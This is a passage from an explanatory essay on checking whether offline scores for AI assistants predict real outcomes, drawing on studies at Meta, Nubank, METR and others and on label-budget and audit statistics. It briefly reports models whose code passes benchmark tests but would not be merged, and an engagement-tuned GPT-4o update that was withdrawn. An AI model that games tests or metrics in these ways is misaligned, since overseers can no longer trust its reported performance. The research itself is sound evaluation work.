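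Another approach is to specify how different the future might be. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) develops a criterion that requires a surrogate to stay positively aligned with the treatment's effect on the outcome under every distribution in a set of possible ones. Someone still has to choose that set, and data on old treatments cannot show whether it covers the next treatment. The relationship between the surrogate and the outcome may also change after the company adopts the rule. The company would not notice this without occasional audits, because it no longer measures outcomes for revisions it ships on the score alone.

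### Simulated users

Some companies want to replace the people in an A/B test with language models that simulate users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) analyses when this can work. It applies the surrogate index, with the simulated response as the early signal and the human outcome as the late one. The company uses human data to learn how to predict the outcome from the simulated response and the user's characteristics. It then runs a simulated experiment and compares the average predictions for the two versions.

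This calibration can correct differences in scale, so the simulated users don't have to behave like people. It still requires surrogacy, meaning that the simulated response captures everything about the version that affects the outcome, and comparability, meaning that the simulated response relates to human outcomes in the new experiment as it did in the human data.

A model's random sampling adds another difficulty. If the calibration is a straight line, noise in the simulated responses shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

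(variance of the signal) / (variance of the signal + variance of the noise / K)

where K is the number of responses averaged for each simulated user. If the signal and the noise have equal variances, one response per user recovers half of the true effect and ten recover 91%.

Persson and colleagues tested the method on 417 Upworthy experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o-mini predicted the click rate of each headline ten times, and the researchers averaged its answers. Real readers clicked less on questions:

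| Estimate | Effect of a question, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Simulated readers, no calibration | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two methods use flexible calibration, which can fit curves. Persson and colleagues conclude that flexible calibration "closes the gap", because the remaining differences from the human effect are not statistically significant. But the best estimate is still about a third too small, and the data are compatible with both a perfect correction and a substantial shortfall. Memorisation of the public archive probably doesn't explain the model's partial success, because the model reproduced very little of the remaining text when given the first four words of each of 300 headlines.

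The same model's ratings of informativeness had almost no relationship with clicks in Schultzberg's test, so it may matter a great deal whether a company asks a model to predict the outcome or to rate something else. But the two tests measure different things. The 417 experiments together give the average effect of one kind of change. A release rule would require predicting which headlines will gain or lose clicks, and the experiments do not show whether simulated readers can do that.

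Human data can reveal a bad calibration, because the average residual should be zero for each version. Persson and colleagues trained three calibrations on the earlier question experiments and checked the average residual across the later ones. The linear calibration clearly failed, and the two flexible ones passed. The later experiments included only 168 headlines, so passing is weak evidence that a calibration is good.

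A deployer can't run this check on a new kind of change until people have experienced it. The calibration for question headlines used other experiments in the same archive, including ones with other question headlines. If the support company let its assistant issue refunds for the first time, it would have no human outcomes to show whether simulated customers respond to refunds as real ones do. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation could help most. They recommend considering a small pilot with real users, whose outcomes can check and correct the simulated estimate. The pilot should be larger when the change is less familiar or a mistake would do more harm, and for a novel, high-stakes change it may have to be close to an ordinary A/B test.

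## What studies found when they compared scores with outcomes

Several organisations have compared real offline scores with what users, buyers or code reviewers did. The results vary widely. In its main test, a predictor at Meta never predicted the wrong direction for an A/B test. By contrast, medical chatbots' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well members of the public did when they used the chatbots.

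### Predicting engagement at Meta

Li and colleagues checked an offline predictor against A/B tests of a deployed conversational assistant. The audit covers 489 comparisons, each between a candidate version and its control, from 27 experiments. For the predictor to work, three things have to line up:

| Layer | What has to match | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Label and outcome | The event the scorer learns to predict must represent the product outcome | Users come back soon because the first answer was no use |
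| Scorer and behaviour | The scorer must respond to real differences between candidates, including behaviour absent from the logs | A new model writes in a style the scorer has never met |
| Test cases and experiment | The cases, the averaging and the calibration must preserve the differences that appear in A/B tests | Every case ends before the turn at which a weak model would lose the thread |

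The audit tests the three layers together. It does not separately validate the first two.

The scorer is a classifier that reads a stored conversation with the candidate's reply and estimates the probability that the user will start a new session within six hours. The raw score is the difference between the candidate's and the control's average scores on the same 4,832 cases. A formula fitted on earlier A/B tests combines the raw score with three other features known before the experiment, including whether the candidate's model is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier to the control's. The team froze this formula before the main test's experiments began.

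The outcome is the change in engagement over seven days. A prediction counts as a call only if its 95% interval excludes zero, and a call is correct only if the A/B result is statistically significant in the same direction. The summary measure is

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + all significant A/B results)

which reaches 100% only if the predictor calls every significant effect correctly and makes no other calls. The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments, and 68 of the comparisons had significant results:

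| | Raw classifier score | Frozen predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| A/B result not significant | 17 | 17 |
| F1 | 34.3% | 81.1% |

This looks like a triumph for calibration, but the improvement came almost entirely from one kind of comparison:

| | 35 comparisons across tiers | 78 comparisons within a tier |
|---|---|---|
| F1, raw score | 3.0% | 63.0% |
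| F1, frozen predictor | 97.1% | 66.7% |
| Wrong-direction calls, raw score | 31 | 0 |
| Wrong-direction calls, frozen predictor | 0 | 0 |

When the two models came from different tiers, 31 of the 32 calls based on the raw score were backwards. The tier feature appears to have corrected them. An earlier group of 90 comparisons showed the same reversal. Removing the tier from the formula brought the reversal back, while keeping only the tier, with the full formula's interval widths, gave an F1 of 97.8%. The team knew each model's tier before running any evaluation, so much of the headline gain reflects information that the classifier did not supply.

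The classifier still contributes something. On another set of 84 comparisons, simpler formulas reached an F1 of 48.2% with the tier alone, 63.9% with the classifier alone and 77.7% with both. The full formula reached 87.3%.

Meta uses the predictor to choose which training checkpoints and system prompts to A/B test, and most of those comparisons are within a tier. For within-tier comparisons, the predictor improved on the raw score by 3.7 points, with a range of 0 to 11.1 when whole experiments were resampled. It found 25 of the 33 significant effects and made 17 other predictions that the A/B tests did not confirm. This is accurate enough to help decide what to test first, but it would be a weak basis for skipping the test.

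The predictions existed before users saw the new versions, but Li and colleagues chose the analysis, including the split by tier, after the outcomes were known. The 113 comparisons are not independent, since several can share a control group and one experiment supplied 36 of them. Giving each experiment equal weight lowers the F1 to 63.0%, compared with 16.0% for the raw score.

Engagement is also a questionable measure of whether an assistant helped. A user may return within six hours because the assistant helped or because it didn't, and the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew had done well on return visits, among other signals. Li and colleagues accept that engagement is not the same as welfare, and they still use randomised experiments as the evidence for a launch.

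### Ten versions of one support agent

Gupta and colleagues reported a strong correlation between offline scores and online results at Nubank, but only for one of their five support agents, the one that answers questions about card deliveries. The correlation is based on ten variants, V1 to V10, each compared with the baseline V0.

For each variant, the researchers plotted the change in the average failure rate found by the judges against the change in customer satisfaction. A survey measured satisfaction straight after the conversation. V8 and V10 cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and had the largest gains in satisfaction, up to 37 points. V6 hardly improved on either measure.

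Ten points are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A measured correlation of 0.8, for instance, would have a usual 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. The team also used the judges' scores to drop unpromising variants, so the data contain little evidence on whether customers would have liked versions that the judges scored poorly.

The ten variants also differed a great deal. V0 could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, so later versions' new abilities, such as reissuing a card, should have improved almost any sensible score along with satisfaction. The variants built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were more alike. The GPT-5 variant failed less often on every criterion except conciseness, and it also did better online.

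The other deployments suggest that the size of an offline gain is a poor guide to the size of the online one:

| Agent | Fall in failures found by the judges | Rise in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery, best variants | 20 to 25 points | 37 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points |
| Credit limits | 15.0 and 11.3 points on two criteria | 4.5 points |

These agents had different judges and different starting points, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But a team that used the card-delivery agent's gain in satisfaction per point of score to predict the gains for the other two would have been badly wrong. Satisfaction also rose for the remaining agents, by 38.3 points for card management and 12.3 for explaining products. But the product agent's self-service rate fell by 1.5 points. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures of requests to the language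 model, which a judge that grades only finished replies would miss.

### Quality ratings and purchases

An overall score can hide large differences between its parts. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on a seven-part quality rubric with purchases on a Chinese matchmaking platform. Parents there pay ¥469 to ¥1,688 for help finding partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 read the sales conversations and graded each part of the rubric from 1 to 5.

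In a pilot with 14 conversations, the 11 that ended without a sale scored higher on average than the three that ended in one (2.70 against 2.48), but the pilot mostly compared human agents with an AI agent. Human agents made all three sales. The AI agent handled ten of the other 11 conversations, and it scored well on remembering details but sold nothing. The researchers had also taken the human conversations from completed sales and picked the AI ones for high engagement.

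The main study therefore used only human agents. It covered 60 conversations, of which 25 led to a verified payment, and this time the buyers' conversations scored higher, at 2.82 against 2.46. The qualities differed widely in their rank correlation with purchase:

| Quality | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing: knowing when to press on and when to wait | 0.35 |
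| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering the conversation | 0.02 |
| Weighted total | 0.27 |

Only the top two remain statistically significant after a correction for testing seven qualities. The total has a weaker correlation than either, as one would expect if it mixes relevant qualities with irrelevant ones. But with 60 conversations, the gap between 0.37 and 0.27 could easily be chance, and Chen and colleagues did not test it.

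They then tried other weights, and giving pacing 40% of the total and memory nothing raised the correlation to 0.35. They had chosen these weights after the pilot, so the new conversations are a partial check. But they also compared six sets of weights on those conversations and reported the best, so the improvement needs confirming on fresh data.

It is not clear that better pacing causes sales. The judge read whole conversations, so the parent's interest in buying may have affected the pacing score. A parent who already wants to buy probably explains their needs more readily and gives the agent fewer chances to push too hard. Adjusting for conversation length did not weaken the link between pacing and sales, but the study did not measure the parent's initial interest. It also compared conversations rather than versions of an agent, so it provides no evidence of trial-level surrogacy, which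 would require that changes in the pacing score between versions predict changes in sales.

The correlations would be much smaller in ordinary use. Buyers made up 42% of the sample but only 319 of the platform's 59,316 conversations, or 0.5%. With buyers that rare, the same gap in average scores for identifying needs would give a correlation of about 0.05. A score with such a low correlation saves almost no labels when a company estimates its overall sales rate.

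### Picking the winner of an A/B test

Some companies sell a more direct forecast, in which a judge predicts which of two designs will win an A/B test. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested this at Squoosh, which has such a product. The team pre-registered the programme, fixing hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the predictions, but added some of the analyses later.

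The tests came from the case library of an agency that redesigns commercial websites to increase sales. For each test, Gemini 3 Flash received screenshots of the old and new pages and voted 16 to 20 times on which had won, with the image order balanced across votes.

The new version had won 257 of the library's 337 decisive tests, probably because teams test changes they expect to work and agencies publish their successes. Someone who always chose the new version would be right 76% of the time but would score zero on Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement expected by chance. On 330 tests, the judge's κ was 0.141 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.248), only a little better than chance.

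A follow-up shows how misleading accuracy can be. It used 109 of the library's tests that the team had kept out of the runs for calibrating the judge's confidence, though an earlier run with different settings had already scored about 103 of them. The judge's votes were unanimous on 33 of the 109:

| | New version won | Old version won |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose the new version | 25 | 2 |
| Judge chose the old version | 6 | 0 |

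The judge was right on 25 of the 33, or 76%, but always choosing the new version would have scored 94%. The judge's κ was −0.10 because it was wrong every time it chose otherwise.

The recorded winners were unreliable. Dooskin recalculated the statistics and found that 148 of 336 winners, or 44%, came from tests without a significant result. On the significant tests alone, the judge's κ fell to 0.108, with an interval from −0.049 to 0.264, so the judge may have had no skill. Dooskin attributes this drop to folk wisdom that the judge and the agency share about what makes a good page, which leads them to agree even where the data do not show which page is better. The drop is small, so it is weak evidence for this explanation.

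A comparison between judges is more persuasive. Changing the model gave a second judge that agreed with the original at a κ of 0.74, and changing the prompt gave one that agreed at 0.88. Each judge agreed with the actual results at only about 0.2. Votes from a single judge were also strongly correlated with one another. If the correlation is r, then m votes are worth about

m / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent votes. The measured correlations ran from 0.34 to 0.51, so a panel of 16 votes was worth only about two.

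Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing did no better than the judges. They assessed 50 tests with significant results, half of them won by the old version, and were right 48.5% of the time. Like the judges, they agreed with one another (κ = 0.53) far more than with the results. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not improve on Flash either. Two screenshots may not contain enough information to predict what visitors will buy.

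The judge appeared to do better when it could abstain. When it gave a verdict only if at least 80% of its votes agreed, it covered 49% of the tests and reached a κ of 0.311 on the significant ones (interval 0.025 to 0.555). However, Dooskin chose this threshold from four after seeing the results. The pre-registered check required unanimous votes and produced the κ of −0.10 above, but from far fewer verdicts than the roughly 140 needed to settle the question. Squoosh has a commercial interest in the answer, though the results it published mostly count against its product.

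### Passing tests and getting code merged

An automated test is a more objective proxy than a judge's opinion, but it can still leave out part of the outcome. In software, a change can pass every test and still be one that the project's maintainers would refuse to merge into its code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

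Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points.

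The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code ranged from poor style to damage elsewhere in the code and failure to fix the issue at all. These problems affected some models more than others, so the tests distorted comparisons between models as well as estimates of each model's performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Opus 4's work. Opus 4 mainly produced working but badly written code where 3.7 Sonnet had failed outright. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, but wrote better code. A team that trusted the tests would have overestimated the gain from the first upgrade and probably underestimated the gain from the second.

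Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions. In its sample, METR found only one issue out of 27 where maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the tests.

The review only approximated a real merge decision. The maintainers had no automated checks to run, and they may have recognised some of the human changes, which would have raised the human baseline. The models could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would. For these reasons, METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model tested also dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap should not be applied to current agents. Merge rates seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that estimate is uncertain (standard error 5.5).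 When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

### Medical knowledge and the people who use it

A medical chatbot depends on its user to describe the right symptoms and then act on the right part of the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or, in most cases, two of ten scenarios about a patient. For each scenario, they named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever source they would normally turn to. Doctors wrote the scenarios and supplied the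 correct answers.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot did just as well at choosing an action and better at naming a condition, with odds 1.76 times as high.

The models almost always named a relevant condition when given the whole scenario, but the transcripts show that they did so in only 66% to 73% of conversations with users. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Participants also failed to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

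Better performance by a model tested by itself did not carry over to its users. Without users, GPT-4o chose the right action 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 did so 48.8% of the time, but neither model's users differed significantly from the people who had no chatbot.

Bean and colleagues also tried two common substitutes for testing with people. The first was a set of 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. Models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with users' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The second was to replace the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. Their results for each scenario were unrelated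 to real users' results when naming conditions and weakly related when choosing an action.

The participants were not ill, and the study measured their answers to written cases rather than their health. The experiment took place in late 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. It also included only three models and ten scenarios, too few to establish how well exam scores rank medical models in general. It does show that a model can have near-perfect knowledge and still not benefit the user.

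### What separates good prediction from poor

The studies differ in outcome, subject and method, so a comparison between them cannot isolate a cause. They also vary in how many versions they compared on the outcome, which is what matters for a release decision:

| Study | Versions compared on the outcome | Basis of the score | Relation to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 113 pairs in the main test | Replies to stored cases, plus features fitted to past A/B tests | Strong across tiers, moderate within them |
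| Gupta and colleagues | Ten variants and a baseline | Real or simulated conversations | Strong, from few variants |
| Chen and colleagues | None | Finished conversations | Moderate for two qualities, weak or absent for five |
| Dooskin | 330 pairs | Screenshots | Barely above chance |
| METR | Five models | Software tests | Too generous, and unevenly so |
| Bean and colleagues | Three models | Exam questions and simulated patients | Weak or absent |

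One difference between the scores is whether anyone had fitted them to the outcome. On 157 comparisons from seven experiments, Meta's calibrated predictor had an F1 of 72.4%. Five other evaluators that the company used, including model-based judges, reached at most 46.7%. The raw classifier, at 55.0%, was not clearly better than the best of these five, even though its developers had trained it on return visits. Scores for general quality do worse still when they measure something that has little to do with what the company values, such as memory in the matchmaking rubric or informativeness in the Upworthy test.

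A larger change can also make the outcome easier to predict, but it does not guarantee a correct prediction. Nubank's judges had the easy task of recognising an agent that had gained the ability to reissue cards. But Meta's raw score did worst on comparisons between models of different capability, even though every A/B result for those comparisons in the main test was significant.

Scores also fail when they leave out a step between the reply and the outcome, as the exam questions did by omitting the patient and the software tests did by omitting the code's maintainer. Simulating the missing step may help. In an exploratory analysis at Meta, letting a simulated user continue 250 conversations for three turns gave an F1 of 79.8%, compared with 68.2% for scoring 1,000 single replies at the same cost. But on a broader set of comparisons, the gain from three extra turns was 6.6 points, with a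 range from −6.7 to 23.7. A simulation can also reveal only the failures it reproduces, and the simulated patients were much better than real people at getting an answer out of a chatbot.

Judges can agree closely with each other whether or not their scores predict outcomes. After Nubank improved the instructions for one of its criteria, pairs of judges agreed at κ values such as 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95, and its scores tracked customer satisfaction. Squoosh's judges agreed almost as closely but could hardly predict a winner.

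## Dividing a budget between labels, experiments and later checks

A company can spend its evaluation budget on judging replies, on reference labels, on experiments with customers, or on checks after a release. The best division depends mainly on how well the judge predicts the outcome and how small a difference the company needs to detect.

### How many labels to buy

Suppose the company judges n replies at a cost of c_S each and labels a random m of them at c_Y each. If it calibrates the scores by regression, the variance of its estimate is approximately

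a/n + b/m

where a/n comes from judging a limited number of replies and b/m from learning the correction on a limited number of labels. One more dollar spent on judging reduces the variance by a/(c_S n²), and one more dollar spent on labels reduces it by b/(c_Y m²). If these amounts differ, moving money to the larger one helps. At the best split they are equal, so

m/n = √(c_S / c_Y) × √(b / a)

Landesberg and Narayan call this the square root law. If the two variance terms are equal (a = b) and a label costs 16 times as much as a verdict, the ratio of labels to judged replies is √(1/16), or one to four. Labels then take four-fifths of the budget. If labels became four times as expensive, the company would halve the number of labels per judged reply, not quarter it.

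With regression, a is ρ²Var(Y) and b is (1 − ρ²)Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between score and outcome. The two terms are equal when ρ is 0.71, which is the better judge's correlation. At the best split, using that judge costs 22% less than buying labels alone for the same precision. For the original support judge, the formula gives more labels than judged replies, which is impossible, so the company should spend its whole budget on outcome labels.

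A company can check its split afterwards by comparing the labels' share of the spending with their share of the variance, which are equal at the optimum. In one setting of Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, with 1,000 judged prompts and 50 labels, the labels accounted for about 44% of the spending but 90% of the variance. The formula gives about 17 labels per 100 prompts. At that ratio, the same budget would have bought roughly 490 judged prompts and 82 labels, and cut the standard error by 13%. Because this large change in the split brings only a small gain, a rough estimate of a and b is good enough.

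If one calibration is used for P policies on the same prompts, judging costs P times as much and the best number of labels per prompt rises by a factor of √P. With four policies, the company would buy one label for every two prompts. This only works if the calibration holds for all four policies.

Many judges do not reduce the number of human labels needed. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared using human labels to check a model's answers directly with using them to estimate a judge's error rates for a Rogan–Gladen correction. The judge reduced the number of labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge on MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have required four times as many labels as checking directly. GPT-5.5 was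 right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. A tuned correction would need fewer labels than Rogan–Gladen, but such a judge would still save few labels compared with checking directly.

### Choosing which replies to label

Labels are more useful where the judge is more likely to be wrong. The company can label those replies more often, provided it knows the probability πᵢ of labelling each one and divides by it:

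V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Sᵢ + (Lᵢ / πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Sᵢ) ]

Here Lᵢ is 1 if the company labels reply i and 0 otherwise. A labeled reply that had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen stands for ten replies, so its residual counts ten times.

Suppose half of 1,000 tickets are easy and half hard, and the judge's only mistake is to pass bad replies, which it does on 4% of easy tickets and 25% of hard ones. The best labelling probabilities are proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, which for a pass-or-fail judge is its error rate. With 100 labels to spend:

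| | Easy tickets | Hard tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rate | 4% | 25% |
| Probability of a label | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| Expected labels | 29 | 71 |
| Weight on each residual | 17.5 | 7 |

The judge overstates the resolution rate by 14.5 points. The weighted average of the residuals recovers this figure, but the plain average is 19 points because most of the labelled tickets are hard. A company that forgot the weights would overcorrect by 4.5 points. Even with a judge six times as error-prone on hard tickets, choosing the labels this way reduces the variance by only about 15% compared with labelling a random tenth of the tickets.

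Tests on real data also show modest gains from choosing which replies to label. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) estimated GPT-4's win rate against Claude 2.1 to within a typical error of five points for about 40% of the cost of labelling everything. Most of the saving came from combining a cheap judge with the right overall labelling rate. Choosing particular replies added little, except on a dataset built from only the most and least certain cases. The reference labels came from another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose verdicts the judge had learned to predict.

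In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and sampled at random within each group. This saved an average of 22.9% of the labels. Two alternatives that gave each question its own sampling probability did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The weights in these alternatives became very large where the small model was confident but the evaluated model was not. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also attributes noisy estimates to extreme sampling probabilities, which it produced by training a predictor on too little data.

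Selective labelling is riskiest when failures are rare. The method in *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) updates its predictions after every label and uses them to choose the next case. It needed fewer labels than uniform sampling on five of seven datasets, including both collections of language-model tests, and more on the other two. On an eighth dataset, with 223 frauds among 142,404 card transactions, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time at the smallest budget, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. The predictor had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the method seldom checked them, even though uniform sampling had half the weight in each case's selection probability.

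The support company would get most of the available gain by dividing its tickets into a few groups and labeling a fixed number chosen at random from each. Easy and hard tickets are natural groups, since the company already reports them separately.

### When an A/B test is cheaper

For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the number of users each arm of an A/B test needs is about

16 × p(1 − p) / Δ²

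where p is the current rate and Δ is the change to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up.) From a 68% resolution rate:

| Change to detect | Users per arm | Time to enrol both arms at 5,000 tickets a week |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | about 970 | under 3 days |
| 1 point | about 35,000 | 14 weeks |

The figures assume one ticket per customer. Several tickets from one customer provide less information than the same number from different customers, so a company that assigns by customer needs more tickets.

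The experiment costs less than validating the judge when choosing between A and B. Auditing A's calibration to within three points would already require B to serve at least 1,000 customers, and an A/B test of about that size measures the difference between A and B directly. The control group adds little to the cost because those customers would have had A anyway.

A validated proxy is more useful when the company can reuse it in many later comparisons, or when experts can supply the labels by reading stored replies. It helps less with very small differences. To detect a one-point change, the company would need about 17,500 outcomes per model, even with the better judge and unlimited free verdicts.

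An experiment can also be too slow or too dangerous. A company with 200 tickets a month would need almost ten months to detect a six-point change, and one that cares about renewals has to wait six months for the first outcomes. A single failure could do serious harm if, for example, the assistant gives medical advice or can move money. A score alone does not justify releasing a model to everyone if it is too dangerous to try on 970 customers. The company can instead have experts review replayed replies, then run a pilot in which staff approve each reply before the customer sees it.

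For ordinary support tickets, testing B is less risky than releasing it untested. Serving B to 970 customers would leave about 58 more tickets unresolved than A would. Releasing B to everyone would leave 300 more unresolved every week.

### The best of many candidates

A team that compares ten prompts and picks the one with the highest score will usually overestimate how good it is. If all ten have the same true value and each estimate has a standard error of 3.4 points (200 labels each), the highest score will exceed the true value by about 5.2 points on average. The expected excess is 1.16 standard errors with five candidates, 1.54 with ten and 1.87 with twenty.

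The team can shrink the estimates before choosing. If true values vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected share of an observed lead over the average that is real is

2² / (2² + 3.4²) = 26%

A five-point lead then shrinks to about 1.3 points. Shrinkage needs a good estimate of how much the candidates really differ, so it is more dependable to set some labels aside and use them only on the winner. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) similarly divides a label budget between proposing candidates, fitting their corrections and choosing among them. Choosing among more candidates takes more labels. A team that wants to claim that several candidates beat the current model also has to adjust for multiple tests, as Landesberg and Narayan do when there are more than five policies.

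Fresh judge scores remove the luck from the winner's estimate but not the judge's bias. The more candidates the team tries, the more likely one wins because it has a feature the judge overrates. Only fresh outcomes, or labels that track them, can correct for this bias.

### When the judge or the users change

A calibration describes one version of a judge on one mix of cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a review system, keeping the prompts and threshold the same. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-ranked selection changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to judges that score essays. Agreement with human scores clearly changed in four of them, but the direction varied. It rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell from 4.5 to 4.6. A company should therefore keep the judge on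 one version where the supplier allows it, and refit the calibration whenever the version changes.

Suppliers can also change a hosted model without notice, so a fall in the average score could mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled replies that the current judge keeps rescoring. Because the replies and labels never change, only a change in the judge can move the gap between its scores and the human labels.

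Li tests for a change with a running total that starts at 1. After each rescored anchor, the monitor multiplies the total by

1 + λ(g₀ − g)

where g is the latest gap between score and label, g₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is a stake set from earlier results. While the judge stays the same, the expected multiplier is 1, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team looks. An ordinary test has no such protection. When Li repeated a standard z-test on a rolling window after every observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. The anchor method attributed a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash to the judge in all 60 runs.

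Anchors stay the same, so they can't reveal a change in the customers. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can lose its agreement with people when user behaviour, company policy or the mix of cases changes, even if the judge does not. Detecting this requires labels on recent replies. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which people relabel about 300 items a week, drawn from those the judge accepted, sent for revision or dropped, with new catalogue items oversampled. If the judge's agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's, the team retunes it, reviews the new instructions by hand and keeps the old ones so it can revert. Because of the oversampling, a team that wants the judge's average error must weight the labels as in selective labelling.

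### Random audits of decisions made on the score

When a company ships or rejects a revision on its score alone, it stops seeing outcomes for that revision. It still runs A/B tests on the uncertain revisions with middling scores, but those tests reveal little about revisions with very high or very low scores.

Schultzberg simulates the case where teams learn to raise the score without helping users. The simulated company considers 150 revisions per period. From the seventh period, improvements in the score beyond two points slightly reduce the outcome instead of raising it. The company keeps shipping about 19 revisions per period, and 31% of them fail to help, compared with a promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

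The remedy is to audit a random share of the revisions that would ship by running an A/B test on each. With a 40% audit rate, the simulated company detects the problem in 96% of runs, typically after 3.5 periods, and returns to testing everything. This cuts harmful releases from 59 to 23 per run. If the company instead uses the audit results only to re-estimate the release rule, without an alarm, 31 remain. After the change, no rule based on the score alone can get the failure rate below 21%, so the company has to stop relying on the score.

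Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate open, but a company can work out a reasonable one from the number of audits it needs. In his support-agent example, shipped revisions should raise the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and a single audit result typically differs from its prediction by about 0.37 points. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the average benefit has fallen to zero, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the company needs

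(1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.37 / 0.38)² ≈ 6 audits

The audit rate is this number of audits divided by the number of releases the company is willing to make before it finds out. If it ships 30 revisions a year based on the score and wants to know within six months, it will make 15 releases in that time, so the rate is 6/15, or 40%. Detecting that the benefit has halved would take about 23 audits, which is more than the 15 releases. A company that ships only six revisions in six months would have to audit all of them, so the release rule would save it no experiments.

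A company can run an audit without delaying a release by keeping a random group of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one. If that group is 10% of users instead of half, the test needs about 2.8 times as many users in total.

The company also needs to audit rejected revisions occasionally, or it won't learn if its score has started to penalise good work. The expected harm per user is higher in these audits because the score predicts that the revision is worse, so it is sensible to run them less often and on a small share of traffic. The company should exclude revisions rejected as unsafe.

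### A dated plan for the support assistant

Suppose the support company gets 5,000 tickets a week, each from a different customer, and starts on Monday 4 January 2027. The results below are typical for the invented resolution rates.

| Date in 2027 | Action | Typical result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Write the specification and fix the models, hand-off rule, test size and analysis date | – | Adopt B only if the whole 95% interval for V(B) − V(A) is above zero |
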